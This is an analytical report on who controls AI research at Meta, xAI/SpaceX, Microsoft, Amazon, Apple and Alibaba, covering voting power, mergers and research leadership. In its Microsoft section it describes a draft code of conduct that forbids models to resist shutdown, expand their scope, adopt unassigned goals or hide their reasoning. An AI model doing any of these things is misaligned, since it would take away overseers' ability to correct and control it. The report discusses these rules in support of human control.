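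Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September, and people downloaded it about 2.5 million times in two weeks. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the laboratory's models that it called frontier-class. 华尔街见闻 reports that the full version scored 56 on an overall intelligence measure, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, and passed about 79% of the tasks in a long-form coding test. Early users complained that it did much worse on their own challenges, such as drawing a lava lamp. They suspected that Meta had tuned it for benchmarks, a suspicion that was inevitable after what happened with Llama 4. Wang replied that the team had aimed for useful everyday tasks rather than showy demonstrations.

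In *Meta's Complicated AI Context*, Siegler (2026) had written in August that Meta had recovered impressively fast but still had trouble building products people wanted. The downloads partly resolve that doubt, but they don't yet show that Muse will earn back spending of more than $130 billion a year.

### Which models to give away

Zuckerberg had been the most prominent defender of open models among the heads of large technology companies, and publishing Llama's weights was a strategic decision as much as a scientific one. Meta doesn't sell computing to other companies on the scale of Amazon or Google, so free models cost it few sales and weakened competitors that charged for theirs. Giving a model away makes less sense for a company that thinks it might sell the model itself.

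Several people told the Financial Times that Wang had argued for more emphasis on proprietary models. Meta's releases then became a mixture.

| Release | Date | Who could use it at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | 2023–2025 | Anyone could download the weights, subject to Meta's licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Users of Meta's own products, and a few outside companies |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Users of Meta's products, and outside developers |
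| A family of open models | September 2026 | Anyone could download the weights |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Users of Meta's products; developers could get only the weaker of two versions |

*Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) called Muse Spark a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg promised new open models later. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) reported their launch in September.

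Outsiders can't tell who persuaded whom to change Meta's policy of openness, one of its best known. Wang appears to have changed Zuckerberg's mind, but Zuckerberg's public letter on "personal superintelligence" in the summer of 2025 had already said that Meta would be careful about what it made open, and Wang and Friedman had helped to write it. LeCun had argued for openness for years, and his departure removed its strongest scientific advocate just as the policy changed.

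### How secure is Wang's position?

| Fact | LeCun | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the votes | Zuckerberg, with a majority | The same |
| Whom the research leader reported to | Chris Cox before the 2025 changes, then Wang | Zuckerberg |
| Who controlled computing and money | Zuckerberg | The same |
| The disagreement | Whether to stake Meta's AI on large language models | Whether to put better models ahead of faster product launches |
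| Who prevailed | Zuckerberg | Nobody clearly; Meta has done both |

In leadership discussions that included Zuckerberg, Wang disagreed with other executives. He prioritized advancing the models, while some colleagues were keener to release AI products quickly. No public account describes Zuckerberg overruling Wang on an important decision, or Wang defying Zuckerberg.

This makes it hard to say how much authority Wang has. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a specialist come into conflict because they prefer different projects. Zuckerberg dealt with that problem by choosing Wang, who shared his preferences. The model predicts that a founder who works on AI every day will win more arguments with the research leader, but that is hard to test when the two rarely disagree. LeCun's case fits the model better, although he had lost control of Llama's direction two years before Zuckerberg became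 so closely involved.

On paper, Wang has more power than LeCun ever had. Meta's safety framework gives the chief AI officer a central role in approving releases, and Wang created the company's new alignment team. But he isn't on Meta's board, and Zuckerberg can take this power back, as he did with the Llama 4 group, which lost its position within about two months of a bad launch. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg set up an Applied AI unit in March 2026 and moved engineers into it, so he was still changing the organisation around Wang.

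Apart from good models, Wang's best protection against dismissal is probably the people he has hired. He told his interviewer that more than 200 researchers report directly to him, an unusually large number for any manager. If many of them joined because of Wang, Meta could lose the team by dismissing him. Dawn Song, a computer scientist, became vice president of AI research in June, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). In August, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) stated that Metz would report to Wang.

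Loyalty to Wang probably doesn't run so deep, though. Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, with offers only he could make. Ruoming Pang, who had come from Apple, left for OpenAI after seven months. Andrew Tulloch, one of the best-paid employees in the industry, delayed his departure until Muse had launched, then left for reasons Albergotti couldn't establish. The delay suggests some commitment to the project, but even his pay didn't keep him at Meta long after the launch.

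LeCun had less power than Wang but was in one respect more secure, because his standing came from decades of published work and no chief executive could take it away. That standing protected his freedom through several reorganisations. Wang's position depends on the judgment of one man, Mark Zuckerberg, who asked him whether a bet of more than $100 billion would work. If the answer turns out to be wrong, Wang is the obvious person to blame.

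### Did Zuckerberg's control help?

The case for founder control looks strong at Meta. Within about three months of Llama 4, Zuckerberg had bought a stake in Scale, replaced the leaders of Meta's AI work and begun hiring researchers from rivals. He then nearly doubled capital spending before the new laboratory had released a model. Eighteen months after the Llama 4 launch, Meta had a model near the frontier and a popular agent. This is the sort of bet Goshen and Hamdani had in mind, because Zuckerberg couldn't have proved to sceptical investors in 2025 that it would succeed.

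A chief executive without Zuckerberg's votes could quite possibly have hired Wang and bought the chips, as the spending at Microsoft and Amazon suggests. Shareholders did dislike Meta's spending at times. Axios' *Meta shares sink on rising AI costs* (2025) reported that the stock fell in October 2025, when Meta raised its spending plans and predicted a notably larger increase for 2026. But TBPN Digest records that the shares were at all-time highs in June 2025, when the hiring spree was already under way, and Peers notes that they rose 6.5% on the day of Muse Spark's release.

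Zuckerberg's votes may have mattered more before 2025, when they kept him in charge through a very expensive mistake. He had bet on the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that few people wanted to use. Reality Labs, the remnant of that bet, makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. It lost $4.5 billion on revenue of $370 million in a single quarter of 2025. If investors had been able to replace him over those losses, they might have done so, and someone else would then have decided how to respond to Llama 4, a decision Zuckerberg made well.

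Meta's other shareholders also bear most of the risk of its AI spending, which they had no way to refuse. Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of the company, so if $100 billion of that spending came to nothing, he would lose $13.5 billion and they would lose $86.5 billion. A total loss is unlikely, because Meta could use the chips for advertising or rent them out. Zuckerberg also has a strong reason to be careful with $13.5 billion of his own at stake.

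The weakest part of the arrangement is Zuckerberg's source of advice. Before committing the money, he asked Wang whether the models would work, and Wang's job, team and reputation all depended on answering yes. Li had doubts but lacked the votes and the technical knowledge to insist on them, and LeCun, who had the knowledge, was leaving. Meta's directors had the formal right to refuse, but Zuckerberg could have replaced them.

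A government can still stop him when a deal falls under a regulator's authority. Siegler notes that Meta bought Manus, a developer of AI agents, but China blocked the deal. Meta usually wouldn't need a regulator's permission to train a model or spend another $100 billion on chips.

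## xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI laboratory, xAI, began in 2023 as an independent start-up, merged with his social network X in March 2025, and became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Like Zuckerberg at Meta, Musk can reorganise his laboratory whenever he likes, but he can also choose which company owns it.

Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI, which he had helped to found a few months after hosting DeepMind's only safety board meeting.

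### How xAI reached SpaceX

The merger with X was a share swap that gave xAI the network's data and a way to reach its users, according to Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both companies. Both were private, so neither had to publish a proxy statement explaining who had approved the price.

The next merger is much better documented because SpaceX later published the contract, the *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026). xAI's only director declared the deal fair to xAI's shareholders. This must have been Musk, since he was a director of xAI. He also signed for xAI as its president. SpaceX's directors approved the deal unanimously, and Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, signed for SpaceX. Johnsen worked for Musk, who helped set his salary.

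The merger needed only a majority of all shareholder votes at SpaceX. Musk had 85.1% of them by May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so he could almost certainly have approved it alone in January. At xAI, the merger needed a majority of all votes and a separate majority of the preferred stock. Outside investors might have been able to block the deal in the second vote, depending on how much preferred stock Musk held. Neither company needed approval from a majority of shareholders other than Musk, a protection that companies often add when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal.

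xAI's shareholders received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own. Those who hadn't consented could demand the fair value of their shares in cash under Nevada law, and people who worked for xAI could choose $75.46 a share for much of their stock. The agreement gave SpaceX's minority shareholders no similar way out. The companies signed on 31 January and planned to close two days later.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put SpaceX's value in the deal at $1 trillion and xAI's at $250 billion. Musk could have gained from a mispriced deal if he owned a larger share of one company than the other. Suppose he had owned 40% of SpaceX and 50% of xAI, and SpaceX overpaid by $10 billion. He would have lost $4 billion on his SpaceX stake and gained $5 billion on his xAI stake, while SpaceX's other shareholders would have lost $6 billion.

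Delaware courts often examine both the price and the process when a controlling shareholder has such a conflict. Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, is more lenient. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) explains that a plaintiff there must plausibly allege knowing misconduct, not just unfair dealing.

SpaceX has also looked outside Musk's companies for AI. In early June, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a partnership with the coding tool Cursor and a potential acquisition of it. Texas law lets SpaceX's board issue authorised shares without a shareholder vote. Stock exchange rules require a vote on some share issues of 20% or more, but 20% of SpaceX was worth about $350 billion at its listing price. The board could therefore approve an ordinary start-up purchase by itself, and shareholders who disliked it could sell their shares.

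### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026. The company raised $75 billion, and the shares closed 19% higher that day, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). Public investors bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk and a few other insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten.

The table uses the share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and leaves out Musk's unexercised options.

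| Musk's holding after the listing | Voting power | Share of all stock |
|---|---|---|
| All the shares he can vote | 82.4% | 46.4% |
| Without the shares he hasn't yet earned | 78.0% | 40.5% |

*Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure for his stake, 48.4%, which probably includes the options.

The unearned shares come from two pay awards. Musk will own one billion of them outright only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, up to $7.5 trillion, and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million depend on market value and on data centres in space that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Musk can already vote all these shares, which carry about a fifth of the votes at SpaceX.

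Musk's unearned shares would matter more if he sold his other stock. Class B shares turn into Class A when their owner sells them to an outsider, so if Musk sold every share he has earned, the unearned ones would make up nearly three quarters of the remaining Class B. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the current eight. Musk could therefore in principle choose most of the board without owning any shares outright.

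Class B shareholders also have the sole power to remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director. Removal takes a majority of Class B votes, and Musk holds more than 90% of them, so only he can fire himself (*Musk cements power in SpaceX IPO*, The Star, 2026). The board cannot dismiss him under SpaceX's charter. At Alphabet and Meta, directors can formally dismiss the chief executive, although the controlling shareholders can then replace those directors.

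The arrangement has no end date. According to the National Law Review, the Council of Institutional Investors wants supervoting shares to expire seven to fifteen years after a listing, which is close to what Bebchuk and Kastiel propose.

### What other shareholders can do

A derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf, is the usual remedy for an unfair deal with a controlling shareholder. At SpaceX, a person or group needs 3% of the shares to bring one. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* put the cost of that stake at roughly $37 billion, based on the February valuation. At the listing price, the stake cost about $53 billion.

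The prospectus lists only one holder besides Musk with that much stock, a group of funds run by Valor Equity Partners. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director, and Valor leases computing equipment to xAI. The only listed holder besides Musk that could sue alone is therefore a business partner of the company. Other investors could combine their shares, but even a group that reached 3% would have to prove something like fraud or a knowing violation of law.

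SpaceX also bars class actions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC’s new* (2026) describes how the company used a new federal policy on shareholder arbitration to combine this ban with limits on courts, jury trials and procedure. Arbitration, which press accounts often stress, is a fallback. Shareholders must first go to a Texas business court, and can seek arbitration only after another court has issued a final ruling refusing to send their case there.

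Shareholder proposals of the kind Alphabet and Meta face every year will be rarer at SpaceX. The company first described the minimum holding needed to submit one as 3% of the voting shares, but its later amendment gave it as $1 million or 3%. The proposer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18%, so a critic of Musk's AI plans would have to ask Musk for support.

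Before the listing, the California pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials objected in writing to half a dozen of the expected rules. Fortune (2026) found all of them in the filing. SpaceX had little reason to compromise because many other investors wanted the shares.

### Tesla, where Musk lacks a majority

Musk also runs the carmaker Tesla, where each share carries one vote. In early 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable building AI and robotics there without about 25% of the votes, and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. His share of the votes at SpaceX is far above the level he said he wanted at Tesla, which was "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can’t be overturned" (quoted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX*, 2026).

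Musk was already building AI outside Tesla, so Tesla's shareholders had reason to take him seriously. In November 2025 they approved a pay package that could raise his stake in the company from 13% to about 25%. SpaceX's prospectus lists his Tesla stake that month as about 20%, probably because it counts shares he could buy with options.

At the same meeting, Tesla's shareholders voted on whether the board should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. The proposal had about 54% support excluding abstentions, but it failed because Tesla counts abstentions as votes against, which cut support to 43%. The margin in favour was also smaller than Musk's own holding, so if he voted for the proposal, most of the other votes, excluding abstentions, were against it.

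The vote was only advisory, and in January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI anyway. ChainCatcher reported that Tesla's stake became SpaceX stock when SpaceX bought xAI weeks later. Tesla received 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, adjusted for a later five-for-one split. Based on the merger's exchange ratio, these replaced about 26.5 million xAI shares, worth $2.0 billion at the merger price, or about what Tesla had invested. The stake was only about 0.15% of SpaceX.

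Because each Tesla share carries one vote, Tesla's investors had a chance to object, which SpaceX's investors don't really have. Their objection didn't stop the investment, because it wasn't binding and the investors were divided. They could still try to replace the board, and Musk couldn't defeat them with his own votes alone.

Neither Tesla's directors nor SpaceX's can make Musk keep his AI work at their company, even though he has a much larger stake in SpaceX. SpaceX's charter lets him own competing businesses and take opportunities to them. SpaceX and Tesla are collaborating on two projects, Macrohard and Terafab, and in June they hadn't settled the financial terms or who would own the intellectual property. Musk leads both companies, so they aren't bargaining as two independent sides.

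### Who leads the research

xAI had twelve founders, including Musk. Half had left by mid-February 2026, less than two weeks after the merger, and by late March press reports had the last of the other eleven leaving. Musk said that month that he was rebuilding xAI because the company hadn't got it right the first time. People leave start-ups for many reasons, and a merger that turns their shares into SpaceX stock is a good moment to go. But losing every co-founder also removed the people with the best claim to share credit for the laboratory, and probably the best chance of changing Musk's mind.

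SpaceX's nine directors and executive officers do not include a separate head of AI research. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chair. In June, SpaceX told investors that it was still assembling a management team for its AI business, and warned of further "leadership turnover" and staff losses.

Musk also publicly sets the laboratory's goals. He signed the statement on SpaceX's website that announced the merger, as Bloomberg reported, and used it to explain the combined company's purpose. This doesn't show that he makes the technical decisions.

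| Fact | xAI since February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who held the votes | Musk, with more than 80% at SpaceX |
| Whom the research leader reported to | Ultimately Musk, who is also chief technical officer |
| Who controlled computing and money | Musk and a board he can elect |
| The disagreement | None is public in any detail; Musk decided to rebuild the laboratory as its co-founders left |
| Who prevailed | Musk |

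Aghion and Tirole's model fits this case awkwardly. It predicts that an overloaded boss will leave more decisions to specialists. Musk runs several companies, and SpaceX warns investors that he doesn't work for it full time. But the prediction depends on the boss approving what the specialists propose, and a boss who replaces them can greatly influence the research in very little time.

### What Musk's control buys

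Musk defends the merger as a way to put AI, rockets and satellite internet in one company, which he called the most ambitious "vertically-integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth" (SiliconANGLE, *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI*, 2026). He argues that data centres on Earth won't get enough energy "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment" (Philyaw and Curriden, *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, 2026). If he is right, a laboratory that can launch data centres on its own rockets has a big advantage. But SpaceX hasn't yet shown that it can run data centres in space at the scale this would require, and Musk's second pay award gives him a personal reason to try.

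Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* reported that the satellite business made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion in 2025, while the AI business lost $1.2 billion. Inside SpaceX, xAI can cover its losses with the satellite profits and the $75 billion from the listing if Musk agrees, whereas an independent xAI would have had to keep persuading investors to cover them.

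Critics see the merger as a rescue of xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt, little revenue, and regulators scrutinising it because its chatbot had spread sexualised images. SpaceX might still have been willing to buy xAI at $250 billion, but a committee of directors with no ties to Musk could have tested that price by negotiating or walking away.

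Musk's large economic stake in SpaceX is a partial answer to the criticism. If SpaceX wastes $10 billion on AI, he loses at least $4 billion, whereas Zuckerberg would lose $1.35 billion if Meta wasted the same amount. This makes Musk less likely to spend SpaceX's money carelessly. His stake protects other shareholders less when SpaceX deals with another company he partly owns, because he may recover his loss through his stake in that company.

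Valor's three computing equipment leases commit xAI's subsidiaries to pay $20.2 billion over the lease terms, and SpaceX or a subsidiary guarantees them. Gracias, who runs Valor, also sits on SpaceX's board committee that oversees executive pay and recommends directors. The exchange's rules would normally require independent directors on such a committee, but SpaceX is exempt because Musk controls it. The audit committee, which is supposed to review new deals with directors' companies, had two members when SpaceX listed.

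SpaceX also sells computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, equal to about 80% of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. SpaceX says it is selling "unused" capacity but acknowledges that it may have to choose between internal and outside demand. Musk has the final say on how much computing to sell to a rival. DeepMind's researchers also compete with Anthropic for chips at Google, but they have a unit head who can take their case to Pichai.

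The US government could still object. It provides about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, and several agencies that buy from the company have some authority to review its mergers on security grounds. That gives them influence over who owns the laboratory, but not much over which models it trains.

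## Research units under chief executives without voting control: Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Alibaba

At Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, no single shareholder can elect the board. This does not seem to have given their research leaders more room than those under Musk or Zuckerberg. Since December 2025, Amazon, Apple and Alibaba have each lost the person who led work on their AI models, and in March 2026 Microsoft took its main AI product away from its research leader.

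| Fact | Microsoft | Amazon | Apple | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the arrangement | December 2026 | December 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Who held the votes | Dispersed shareholders | Dispersed shareholders; Jeff Bezos has under 10% | Dispersed shareholders | Dispersed shareholders, but a partnership of managers nominates most directors |
| Whom the research leader reported to | Mustafa Suleyman to the chief executive | Rohit Prasad to the chief executive; his successor in research to Peter DeSantis | John Giannandrea to the chief executive; his successor to the head of software | Lin Junyang to the head of the group's AI laboratory |
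| Who controlled computing and money | The chief executive | The chief executive; DeSantis also runs chip design | The chief executive and the finance chief | The chief executive |
| The disagreement | None is public; the closest is how near the frontier to stay | None is public | How many chips to buy | Reportedly, how to organise the model team |
| Who prevailed | The chief executive's view | – | The finance chief | Management |

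The Microsoft column is current. The other columns describe what the companies had announced or the press had reported by the dates shown, and they may be out of date because people in these roles change jobs often.

### Microsoft

Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, joined Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, an AI start-up he had also helped to found. Microsoft hired him, the chief scientist Karén Simonyan and most of the staff without buying the company, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Britain's competition regulator decided that this counted as a merger, but allowed it. Public accounts of the deal mention no ethics board or promise of autonomy like the one DeepMind got from Google in 2014.

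Suleyman's new job was to run consumer AI, including the Copilot assistant. Even if Nadella had given him complete freedom, he couldn't have built a frontier model, because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI ruled it out. Goldman and Kahn (2025) explain in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the agreement barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing it could use to train a model.

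Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated in October 2025. The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence ‘aligned to human values’ in shift from OpenAI* reports that the new terms allowed Microsoft to set up a superintelligence team, which Suleyman announced on 6 November with himself as leader and Simonyan as chief scientist. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* quotes him as wanting Microsoft to train frontier models "of all scales with our own data and compute".

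Four months later, Nadella took Copilot away from Suleyman. He merged the consumer and business versions and put Jacob Andreou, one of Suleyman's product managers, in charge of both. Andreou now reports to Nadella, with a secondary reporting line to Suleyman. *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (Millward, 2026) describes the same arrangement in October.

The change may have suited Suleyman. In *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella wrote that the two of them had been working towards the plan for some time, and Suleyman wrote that he could now put all his energy into models and that his long-term computing plan was "locked". If it was, he gave up a product but secured the computing that DeepMind's researchers have to queue for, which is a good trade for someone who wants to build models. But neither man specified in his memo how much computing Suleyman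 got.

Copilot was also doing poorly. Herrera (2026), in *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy*, reports that only about 4.5% of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paid for Copilot features, and that the free version Suleyman had run was far behind ChatGPT. Those results would have given Nadella more reason to find a new manager. Both explanations are probably partly right.

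Andreou oversaw 11,000 people by June, according to *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot* (Constantin, 2026). In another change below Suleyman, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) names Ali Farhadi as the leader of the superintelligence team in August. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI on 7 December, when *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported on a conference appearance.

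### Whose models run Copilot

In the summer of 2025, Microsoft customers were complaining that Copilot was bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella* reported. Charles Lamanna, a product executive, asked Nadella to pay Anthropic for better models, in an argument that didn't involve Microsoft's research leader.

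According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that summarises the report, Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, and its commercial chief objected to Anthropic's price. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models did better at Excel calculations and made better-looking slides. Microsoft is now on track to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year. Copilot has more than 30 million business users, over twice as many as in January. Lamanna runs an organisation of about 25,000 people that includes Office.

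In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Nadella had the formal authority, and Lamanna, a product manager, was the informed specialist whose evidence settled the matter. Suleyman's unit has to compete with the Anthropic and OpenAI models in Copilot. An in-house model that replaced Anthropic's could save up to $2 billion a year in fees, less the cost of running it. Replacing OpenAI's would save no fees, so the new model would have to be better or cheaper to run. Nadella's March memo accordingly listed lower costs among the aims of the superintelligence work, alongside test results, business customers' needs and research breakthroughs. Copilot already uses a Microsoft model, though one far short of superintelligence, to send each task to the cheapest model that can do it well.

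Suleyman's public ambitions have moved in the same direction. In November 2025 he told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team culture focused on "developing the absolute frontier", though he expected this to take several years. On 7 December 2026 he said he was deliberately keeping his models two or perhaps three months behind the leaders because staying in front all the time costs too much. 财联社's *不追求最前沿！微软AI负责人：落后顶尖模型三个月是刻意为之* (2026) adds that he saw no need for the absolute frontier when Microsoft's customers could already get the leading models through its cloud. Nadella had called a lag of three to six months a very good position the month before.

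The argument about cost is sound for a company with rights to OpenAI's models, although a laboratory that is behind has an obvious reason to call the gap deliberate. Suleyman still plans to use a thousand times as much computing to train models as is used today. He has accepted a limit on expensive experiments at the frontier, where a research leader would normally want the most freedom, and nobody has reported that Nadella forced this on him.

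### A code of conduct from the research unit

Suleyman has had more visible influence over how Microsoft's models should behave. On 14 September 2026 his unit released a draft code of conduct for the models it builds and gave the public six weeks to respond. The draft took five to six months to prepare, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft will guide model development from 2027.

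Rosenbacke and colleagues list its four constraints. A model must never:

- resist correction or shutdown;
- expand its scope without authorisation;
- adopt goals nobody gave it;
- hide its reasoning from human auditors.

They approve of the shutdown rule but object that it covers only the machine. Someone at Microsoft still needs the authority to shut the system down and has to decide when to use it. Suleyman has said that Microsoft would halt a system that threatened to go rogue, but that doesn't settle whether he could do it over Nadella's objection.

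The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, while much of Copilot runs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so for now it places little burden on the product divisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a boss can easily delegate this decision, since Suleyman cares about it a great deal and Nadella loses almost nothing. It would be a better test of Suleyman's authority if the rule on scope delayed an agent that Lamanna or Andreou wanted to launch.

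### Amazon

In 2023 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, put Rohit Prasad in charge of a new group working on artificial general intelligence. Prasad had been head scientist for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, so the research began close to a product. His group built the Nova models, which Amazon announced in December 2024 and sells through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services.

On 17 December 2025 Jassy told staff that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. Jassy moved the group into a new organisation that also designs Amazon's chips and works on quantum computing, and put Peter DeSantis, a veteran of the cloud business, in charge. Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined Amazon from a start-up in 2024, took over frontier model research within the new organisation. DeSantis reported to Jassy, so the head of frontier research was now two steps below the chief executive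 instead of one.

Amazon had presented its second generation of Nova models only two weeks before the change, so a missed launch doesn't explain the timing. Jassy praised Prasad's work and said he made the change because of the advantage of designing models, chips and cloud software together. That advantage is as much about cost as science, because a model that trains well on Amazon's own chips doesn't need Nvidia's more expensive ones. The change also let one executive settle disputes between the model and chip teams without going to Jassy.

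By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on Amazon's chips. DeSantis took charge of both a laboratory that competes with Anthropic and the chips that Anthropic uses. A new chip that worked well for Claude but poorly for Amazon's own Nova models would still be a commercial success for him.

Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers and uses it in the new version of Alexa. If Nova falls behind, customers can switch to Claude without leaving Amazon. This protects the company but weakens its own researchers' requests for more chips. They have to show that Amazon would earn more by giving them the chips than by renting the chips to Anthropic, in which it also owns shares. There is no public record of Prasad making this argument.

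Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, has no public role in the change. Under Amazon's safety framework, warnings about dangerous capabilities would now go to DeSantis, among others. DeSantis is also responsible for the model's commercial success, a conflict of interest much like Meta's.

### Apple

John Giannandrea, who had run search and AI at Google, joined Apple in 2018 and reported to Tim Cook, chief executive since 2011. Giannandrea held the job for seven years, longer than Prasad or Suleyman, and for most of that time Apple's AI research had little visible effect on its voice assistant, Siri.

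Apple's disagreement, which was about computing, is better documented than those at the other three companies. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Giannandrea had asked in 2023 for money to buy more AI chips. Cook approved doubling the budget, but Luca Maestri, then the finance chief, cut the increase by more than half and encouraged the team to use its existing chips more efficiently. Cook's approval did not secure the full increase for Giannandrea, just as Page's sympathy did little to help Hassabis once Pichai objected, though Page, unlike Cook, had a founder's votes.

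In June 2024 Apple advertised a Siri that would understand a user's personal information and act across apps. In March 2025 it postponed those features. Bloomberg reported within two weeks that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products and had moved Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro headset. Rockwell worked under Craig Federighi, the head of software. Giannandrea still ran research and the team that built Apple's own models.

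On 1 December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire the following spring. Amar Subramanya, who had worked on Gemini at Google and then briefly at Microsoft, became Apple's senior AI researcher. As a vice president under Federighi, who was responsible for shipping Apple's software, he took over its models, machine learning research and AI safety. Other executives took over the rest of Giannandrea's organisation.

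By then the product side was already looking outside Apple for models. Bloomberg had reported in June 2025 that Apple was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI for Siri. Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's own model team, left for Meta soon afterwards. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion a year.

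For a company of Apple's size, that is a very cheap way to get a frontier model, and far less than Meta pays to build its own. Using Google's model also means that Google now makes some of the decisions Giannandrea's team used to make, such as what to train and when. Apple can still choose how to adapt the model, where to run it and when to release the result.

### Alibaba

Alibaba's ordinary shares carry one vote each, but its shareholders have less power than those at the other three companies. A group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership, which had 17 members in mid-2025, has the right to nominate up to a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting.

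The Alibaba Partnership could nominate five directors on a board of nine. Shareholders could keep voting down its nominees, but they couldn't fill those five seats with their own candidates. Changing the rule takes 95% of the votes cast at a shareholder meeting, so just over 5% can block a change. Partners elect new partners by a 75% majority, with one vote each. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, and Joe Tsai, the chair, are both Alibaba co-founders and partners. Wu can't outvote the shareholders as Zuckerberg can at Meta, but he is much harder to remove than Nadella is at Microsoft.

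Alibaba's main AI models, Qwen, come from Tongyi Lab, which was part of the company's cloud business under Zhou Jingren. Lin Junyang was Qwen's technical lead and its best-known representative among outside developers, who could download many of the models for free. This gave him a reputation well above his rank, which was at least two levels below Wu's.

In early March 2026 Lin announced on social media that he was stepping down, without giving a reason. A colleague wrote publicly that leaving hadn't been Lin's choice. Chinese press accounts linked his departure to a reorganisation. Lin's team had handled every stage of training its models, and management reportedly planned to split that work between separate groups. The split would have removed much of Lin's authority even if he had kept his title. At a staff meeting after the announcement, employees reportedly complained that they were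 short of computing power, and Wu replied that he should have known sooner.

Within days Wu accepted the resignation and formed a group of himself, Zhou and another executive to direct resources to the company's models. Later that month he put Tongyi Lab into a new AI business group that he ran. This partly reverses the order of events in Aghion and Tirole's model, since Wu took direct charge after losing the specialist.

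The accounts of the meeting are anonymous, and the planned reorganisation may have had good technical reasons. Alibaba had launched a consumer Qwen app the previous November and was promoting it heavily, so pressure to serve products is a plausible cause. The evidence for such pressure is weaker than at Apple, where a product had visibly failed.

### What triggered the changes

| Company | Change | Main trigger | Outside model in use | Board or shareholders recorded as the cause |
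|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Suleyman gives up Copilot | Weak product; new freedom to build models | OpenAI's and Anthropic's | No |
| Amazon | Prasad leaves; models join chips | Cost and joint design | Anthropic's | No |
| Apple | Giannandrea loses Siri, then leaves | Missed product | Google's | No |
| Alibaba | Lin leaves | Reported reorganisation | None comparable | No |

Some shareholders sued Apple in June 2025, alleging that it had misled them about how soon the new Siri would be ready, but they did not seek a new head of research. Herrera reports that Microsoft's shares had fallen by a double-digit percentage in a year as investors worried about its reliance on OpenAI and its heavy spending on data centres.

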